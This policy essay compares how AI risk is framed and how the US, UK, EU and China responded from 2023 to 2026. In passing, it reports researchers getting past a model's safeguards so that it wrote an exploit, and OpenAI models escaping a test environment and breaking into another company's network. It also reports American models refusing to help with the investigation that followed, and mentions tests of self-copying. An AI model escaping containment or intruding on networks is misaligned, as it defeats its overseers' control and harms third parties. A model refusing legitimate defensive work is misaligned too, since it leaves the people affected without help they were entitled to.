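On severity, imminence, enemy and response, the two appeals differ less than their labels suggest. Both concern human survival and neither names an enemy. The Beijing statement, supposedly the calmer one, is more urgent because only it gives a timeframe for the possible harm. The main difference is that the Beijing statement describes a response and the 2023 statement does not. This allowed people who disagreed about the remedy to sign the 2023 statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who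 continued building more capable models.

*The Problem*, an essay by the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a clearer example of framing AI as a threat to humanity. It predicts that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would act to "disempower and wipe out humanity", which makes the system itself the enemy. The institute wants the world to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, and to build an "off switch".

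*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares this essay with two others. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen treats stagnation and regulation as the enemy and wants technology to advance without restraint. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on harm to marginalized communities today and wants people to be able to refuse a harmful system. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each vision narrows the policies its supporters will consider. However, they chose one manifesto for each camp, and people write manifestos to connect a description of the world to a demand.

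### Extinction, jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which warnings might move people to act. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

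Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons had a modest effect overall and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method forces people to choose between messages, so it gives a ranking, and a message that came last could still persuade many people who read it alone. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality sharply lowered the mental health average, and without that line the theme scored about zero. Other descriptions of extinction might likewise have scored better. The researchers measured which messages people found compelling but did not check whether those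 people later signed a petition or called a legislator. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications organizations, which have an interest in finding messages that mobilize people.

Some researchers suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They took these explanations from research on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly for AI. Low acceptance is probably not the whole problem, because people can believe a danger is real and still not vote on it. Polls the researchers cite show about 60 percent of people worried about losing control of AI, but respondents in their own survey of roughly 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

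Trippenbach and colleagues therefore propose campaigning on harms people already recognize. Public anger about teenagers who died by suicide after talking to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and liability for developers, and regulators could later apply the same powers to catastrophic dangers. They say the plan could also fail if legislators stop at age limits and parental controls. Regulation of catastrophic dangers would not follow automatically, because auditing how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager requires different skills from testing whether it can help make a virus.

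Some critics have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

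The catastrophic headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop was just short of statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

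Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the idea that worrying more about extinction makes people worry less about bias or fraud. The participants were members of the public who answered questions right after reading, so the results don't settle whether legislators, research funders or regulators shift their limited time and money between these dangers. An agency with ten inspectors has to choose which dangers to assign them to, even if its staff worry about all of them.

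Research on climate change suggests that security language can also put people off. In *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012), Myers and others gave Americans news articles that presented climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. Across different groups, the health articles were the most likely to produce feelings associated with support for action. The security articles may have angered people who already doubted or dismissed climate change, whom campaigners often hope to reach with a military argument. However, the experiment measured emotions, and angry readers may oppose the messenger without changing their views on policy. AI also differs from climate change because there is a more obvious foreign rival. The weapons messages in Trippenbach and colleagues' test appealed to Trump voters, so a security frame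 for AI may divide audiences along other lines.

### The race with China

Most Americans think it is important for the United States to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72 percent of about 2,000 people surveyed rated the importance of U.S. leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that only 22 percent considered it not too important or not at all important for the United States to be the world leader in AI.

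When pollsters make people choose between AI safety and faster innovation or a lead over China, however, more of them usually choose safety. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, from the polling firm Change Research, reports that in March 2025, 62 percent of American voters wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation, while 20 percent preferred fewer rules. In April 2026 the firm added China to the choice. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority still preferred stricter rules, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. TIME reported on a poll for the AI Policy Institute in which half of voters chose safety limits on all countries and 23 percent chose outpacing China.

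Sponsors may have influenced the wording of some of these polls. The AI Policy Institute argues for caution, and a coalition of artists' groups commissioned the survey in Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. The two Change Research polls can't show the effect of mentioning China, because they took place more than a year apart and the questions differed in other ways. The polls also don't measure whether people would still choose safety after hearing a senator argue that the rule would hand victory to China.

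An experiment could isolate that effect by randomly choosing who hears about the rival. No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether mentioning a race with China changes support for AI regulation. The closest is a 2019 experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which measured views on military investment and on cooperation with China. All participants first read that an AI arms race was beginning, so there was no comparison group that heard nothing about a race. Some then read one of three short articles, quoting a national security official who wanted the United States to stay ahead, Elon Musk on the danger that a race could cause a catastrophic war, or Stephen Hawking on the same danger and on using AI for the good of all people.

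Only the Musk article clearly changed people's views, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. The nationalist article had little effect, perhaps because everyone had already read about the race. Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, although both concerned a catastrophic war. The messenger, the exact wording or chance could explain the difference. Many respondents also saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Of those who wanted to cooperate with China, 29 percent also wanted more investment in military AI.

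Other experiments show that messages can change support for regulation, or that people value international rules, but they don't test the race framing itself. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that praise for AI's environmental benefits lowered support for regulating it among 2,142 Americans. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries judged proposed regulations with varying features. On average, they favored safety over innovation and international over national regulation. The informal test in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* did use a story about a Chinese breakthrough, but it asked only 42 people from an online channel to estimate the chances of cooperation between the two countries.

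Researchers could test directly, without much difficulty, whether mentioning China lowers support for a safety rule. They could describe the same rule to everyone and tell a random half that China is close behind. If support without the reminder were 62 percent, they would need about 1,500 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point drop. They should also ask about an international agreement, because fear of China may change which rules people want without making them want fewer. *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) reports that some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

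Evidence about Chinese audiences is thinner. Corvino and Li (*Survey*, 2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities and found that 80 percent expected AI to do more good than harm. These students may later advise or join the government, but in 2024 they were not the audience whose consent Chinese leaders needed.

American voters may not be the enabling audience either. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says it is an open secret in Washington that adding the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Trump canceled the signing of an order on testing new AI models a few hours before the ceremony because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Two weeks later he issued a version that cut the voluntary testing period before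 a model's release from ninety days to thirty.

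## What governments did under each framing of AI

The United States and China competed over AI from 2023 to 2026, but the American government twice changed how it presented the technology. Officials first described AI as a set of risks to manage, then as a race to win, and in June 2026 as a source of attacks that they had to stop within hours. Because the framing changed while the rivalry continued, this period allows a comparison that the history of nuclear and biological weapons seldom offers. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies also narrowed the gap with the leading American ones, the presidency changed parties, and the models became much more capable.

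### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden signed *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on October 30, 2023. It framed AI mainly as a risk, and put national security last in a list of dangers that began with fraud and discrimination. Most of it instructed federal agencies. Its main requirement for AI companies was that anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations tell the government how they were protecting the model's weights and how it had performed in safety tests. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models.

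Both demands rested on laws meant for emergencies. The first relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) is a policy brief about how a president could lawfully apply that act to AI. For the second, the White House notified Congress that the order was a further step in the national emergency Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

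A simpler explanation for Biden's use of existing powers is that Congress had passed no general AI law, so the powers alone don't show that his order was a securitization. The duties it imposed were routine. A company sent in its report and carried on, and the order didn't let officials block a release because the report was alarming. It therefore restrained companies only weakly, though it would have given the government early notice of a dangerous model.

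Biden chose this framing at home despite the rivalry with China. Two weeks before he signed the order, his administration tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 he signed another order, on data centers and their power supply, in which he stressed that the country must remain competitive (Federal Register, 2025).

Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement whose stated aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Tech Policy Press, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In it, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (White House, 2025). The OECD (2026) describes the change as a turn from risk management toward removing regulatory barriers.

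Party politics explains the timing of the revocation better than rivalry with China does. The Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors with a cheap and capable model that same month, but Trump had promised the revocation during the 2024 campaign, well before that model existed. The revocation is still partial evidence of racing, since a government gave up a safety rule and cited American leadership as its reason. There is no public record of a developer skipping a particular test because of it, and several companies voluntarily continued to give government testers early access to their models.

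### Manhattan Projects on paper

The most explicit proposal for a crash program came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. In November 2024, its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence. The commission wanted AI, cloud and data center companies to get multiyear contracts, and their supplies to get the highest military priority. The program would have had nearly every feature of a crash program. The commission offered little public evidence that China was attempting anything similar.

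Congress did not create the program. The commission could only advise, and its framing was predictable because its job is to look for dangers from China. Like the people who gave early warnings about a German atomic bomb, the commission had not yet convinced those who controlled the money.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. Many of its recommendations fit the title, including faster environmental approval for data centers and taking a state's AI rules into account when agencies awarded federal money. But the plan also contained measures that would fit a risk framing. Officials were to fund research into how models work internally, require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, and test leading models for national security dangers. Few of these precautions slowed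 American developers, which may be why the administration included them.

Trump went further against the states in December 2025, when he ordered the attorney general to challenge their AI laws in court. His order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins with the claim that AI leadership will promote American security and "dominance across many domains". A ten-year ban on state AI laws had already failed in Congress, and the order was a second attempt at what Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice. An order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and companies still had to follow the laws in California and New York.

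The Genesis Mission came closest to a Manhattan Project in its language. When Trump launched it in November 2025, he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Energy Department was to connect its supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models for research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. It had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to demonstrate a first working capability on one of them.

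The measure was much less extreme than the framing. It had the deadlines and presidential comparison of a crash program, but none of the other signs. The work depended on ordinary appropriations, and it aimed to speed up science with AI rather than to build superintelligence before China.

One reason may be that the government didn't need to pay. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent well over $300 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. That is roughly ten times what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. No investor would have financed a uranium separation plant in 1942, but investors financed AI without any declaration of emergency, and the state could support them by removing obstacles. Competition between the companies could also explain the spending without the national-security framing or rivalry between states.

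### A ban that lasted nineteen days

The events of June 2026 fit this pattern less easily. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and officials began to worry about what such models could do to American networks.

Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which mixed two framings. The opening paragraphs repeated the language of dominance and attacked burdensome regulation, but also warned of "new national security considerations". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the order presents AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

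The order created a classified set of tests of models' hacking abilities, after which the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". It also created a voluntary arrangement in which a developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. Trump explicitly stated that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. Carnegie reports that the testing period was shortened because of the American lead over China, which is some evidence of racing within a measure that also added caution.

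Anthropic released two models a week later. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations that defend computer networks. Amazon researchers then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

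This is an unusually clear case of restraint by the standard used for earlier technologies, because a government made a developer stop selling a product it wanted to keep selling. It is less clear how much danger this removed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model tested, including a Chinese one, could write the same exploit. If so, losing access to Fable 5 would hardly have hindered an attacker. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

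The legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules let the Commerce Department notify one company confidentially that it needs a license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the department's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, yet applied it to foreigners from every country. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code, and the essay concludes that calling this an export stretches the rules considerably. The department might have replied that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on millions of such answers, a technique called distillation.

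The dispute ended without a ruling on that question. Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. The suspension lasted nineteen days, a little under half as long as the delay Anthropic chose for its next model in November.

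OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. Two White House offices asked it to give its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), no American administration had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI complied on June 26, starting with about 20 companies, but said it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad release in July.

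Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, calls the result "de facto licensing" in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened other companies, so no later request to them was truly voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different political direction. Just Security, writing about the order, argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system that Congress had not authorized. That may be true of a formal system, but an informal one is harder to challenge because a company that agrees to a request has nothing to appeal.

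### What best explains the brake

Rivalry with China does not explain the June restrictions well, because most of the people who emphasized it opposed them. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, recalled that the president had committed to winning a global race by favoring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The risk consultancy RANE (2026) also warned that the restrictions could hand Chinese competitors a victory.

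Another possible explanation is a feud between the administration and Anthropic. In March 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not seriously frightened by Fable 5 and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. OpenAI's treatment counts against this as a full explanation, since it had no comparable dispute with the administration and still had to wait. However, Anthropic received an order after its launch that took effect immediately, while OpenAI received a request before its launch. Hostility may explain why the first measure was so severe, but it doesn't explain why officials acted at all.

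The most likely reason officials acted is that they had come to see the models themselves as a means of attack. The Genesis Mission and the Action Plan treated AI as something to build before an enemy did. In June, officials treated it as a product that an enemy could immediately use against the country, whoever had built it. The nation is the referent object in both of these national-security framings, but officials' view of how harm would reach it had changed, as it had with Nixon's decision on biological weapons.

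The administration did not apply this view consistently. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the completed testing framework covers only closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, and leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. An official worried mainly about attacks would want to examine an open model more carefully, since nobody can recall it once people have copied it. Fear of attacks seems to explain the testing, but the exemption, one of the framework's largest gaps, makes more sense as help for American open models competing with Chinese ones.

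### Secret rules

The administration finished the framework around the beginning of August but did not publish it. Axios' sources described a seemingly loose document. It limits which employees can use a model during the government's review and requires detailed records of their access, but it doesn't clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. Companies not invited to the White House briefings did not learn what it contained.

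Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group wanted the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is the seven-page framework. Another 28 are messages, almost all emails to AI companies, that identify the partners who could use a model before its release. Officials claimed that disclosing classified material could cause "grave damage to national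 security".

The secrecy extended to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, which used to release reports on the models it examined. In June, officials told the center to pause publication, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Gizmodo summarizes.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A test of hacking ability loses its value if developers can train their models on the questions, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. Those reasons do not apply to rules about which models need a review or how a company can appeal. If these rules were public, a small developer could prepare for a review, a legislator could judge whether the threshold was too high, and a voter could see whether the president was favoring a donor's company. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The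 Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

Five Democratic senators objected on the administration's own grounds. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) of August 3, they argued that customers who cannot predict when an American model will disappear will choose a Chinese one. Their evidence included the share price of a Chinese laboratory, which roughly doubled after the June suspension, but this is better evidence of investors' expectations than of customers' behavior. A better example is from July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. That company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help.

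The senators asked for public standards, an appeals process and a law to authorize both, not an end to government review of models. Anthropic likewise called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to every leading developer. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The draft scores each technique by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still takes and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon finding would probably have scored low on such a scale, and officials might have requested a repair instead of a shutdown.

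NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order built much of what a compulsory system would need, because the government can now measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. After the escapes, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reports and powers to investigate. An emergency measure can therefore make lasting precautions easier to introduce. In early December 2026, however, the administration's review still depended on rules the public could not read.

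### Britain's change of name

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. On February 14, 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

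Much of the institute's work stayed the same. It had already tested whether models could help with weapons and hacking, and it kept studying how people might lose control of AI. In April 2025 it published tests of whether models could copy themselves onto other computers. That July, with partners from several countries, it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems follow human intentions. It kept publishing, and no crash program followed. Under the "security" label, the institute dropped bias from its agenda but did not add a foreign enemy, which supports the view that the label alone is a poor guide to the response.

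On 14 February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, probably more for foreign policy reasons than because it had reassessed the danger. Three days earlier, it had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. That June, the United States removed "safety" from the name of its own testing institute. The British institute could not stop a release under either name, since developers let it test their models voluntarily.

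The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, used much stronger language on November 30, 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. The speech frames the technology as a danger to humanity as a whole. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so the speech has not yet imposed a duty on anyone. Because Britain isn't close to leading the race for the most capable models, it gives up less by proposing limits than the United States or China would, and its restraint is a weaker test of whether this framing can change what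 governments do.

### The European Union's tiers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the fullest example of riskification. It sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens' general behavior in ways that lead to unfair treatment. High-risk uses, including hiring and medical devices, require risk assessments, records and human oversight. Chatbot providers mainly have to make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and the law adds no new duties for most other uses.

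Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Since August 2025 its developer has had to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules restrain developers through binding safety conditions, without naming a rival.

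The EU AI Act has two weaknesses that matter for catastrophic danger. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the reporting duty depends on the definition of a serious incident. The law defines one by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A model's escape from a test might not qualify if it caused no such harm, although regulators would learn a great deal from it. The law also exempts AI used only for military or national-security purposes, where the pressure from a rival is usually greatest.

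In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the high-risk rules. Rules for uses such as hiring would move from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The proposal did not postpone the duties for the most capable models. The technical standards companies needed were late, and industry and Washington were also pressing the Commission to make European business more competitive. Economic rivalry therefore affected the timetable, while the framing and basic structure of the law stayed the same.

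### China's export controls

Zeng describes how Chinese officials present AI as a security matter, but many of their domestic rules look like ordinary regulation. Since 2023, generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, from the news site AsiaOne, reports that the draft covers running a restricted model overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in June, when it treated a foreigner's conversation with Fable 5 as an export. Under the Chinese draft, a company could keep selling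 access to foreign customers while its model stayed on servers in China.

The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse, and some of the controls might do so. But the draft exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases, and it places no limit on what Chinese laboratories may build. A government mainly afraid of the technology would have restricted its own laboratories first. Rivalry between China and the United States explains the draft better, as it does the American limits on chips. Both governments are withholding knowledge or equipment from each other while development continues.

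### Declarations on humanity's behalf

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. Two of the three great powers in Sears's theory thus agreed on the danger but not on any limit, and the declaration was easy to sign because it required so little of them.

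Fewer of the important governments signed later texts. On November 9, 2026, six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside tests "where appropriate". That phrase lets each company decide when the promise applies, so a company could skip a test before a hurried release without breaking its promise. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

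Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Guterres cannot compel governments, so his enabling audience is the same group of states that stayed out of the Paris Call. Rivalry could plausibly explain their absence, but American officials also opposed international AI regulation in principle, and Google and Meta have commercial reasons to avoid outside tests.

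### The cases side by side

The scores below follow the four outcomes defined earlier. "Partial" means a measure shows some signs of an outcome, and the last column gives the explanation that fits best so far.

| Case | Framing | Restraint | Crash program | Secrecy | Racing | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Risk to the public | Partial: reports on large models | No | Little | No | Framing |
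| Revocation, 2025 | National competition | No: removed a duty | No | Little | Partial | Party politics |
| Commission proposal, 2024 | National threat from China | No | Proposed only | None | Proposed only | The commission's task |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | National competition | Little | No | Little | Partial | Rivalry |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | National competition | No | Partial: deadlines, ordinary funds | Some vetting of users | Not shown | Rivalry |
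| US order and restrictions, 2026 | National threat from AI misuse | Yes, for weeks | No | Yes | Partial: shorter review | Framing, perhaps with a feud |
| British institute, 2025 | Security in name, mostly risk in content | Voluntary only | No | Little | No | Foreign policy |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Risk to people and their rights | Yes, lasting | No | Little | Partial: proposed delays | Framing, weakened by economic rivalry |
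| China's draft controls, 2026 | National security | Partial: exports only | No | Partial | Not shown | Rivalry |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Risk to everyone | Voluntary only | No | None | No | Rivalry and commercial interest |

In these cases, the framings with the strongest language about a foreign rival never led to a full crash program. The June restrictions were the only measure that took a leading model off the market, and only the European law imposes broad safety conditions indefinitely. There is only one case of each, so a different president or company could have changed the pattern.

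The American cases also differ in whose approval they needed. Biden's order and the June letter needed only the executive branch, while the commission's program needed Congress to fund it. A threat framing may therefore look more effective at stopping a product than at building one only because an official can stop a product with a letter. If Congress had given the president a large AI fund in 2024, the same speeches about China might have produced a different result.

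Secrecy makes the scores less certain. In 1944, someone who could read only public documents would have missed the Manhattan Project. A new data center is hard to hide, but a government could run a classified program inside a company's existing data centers, and this table would still list it as "No".
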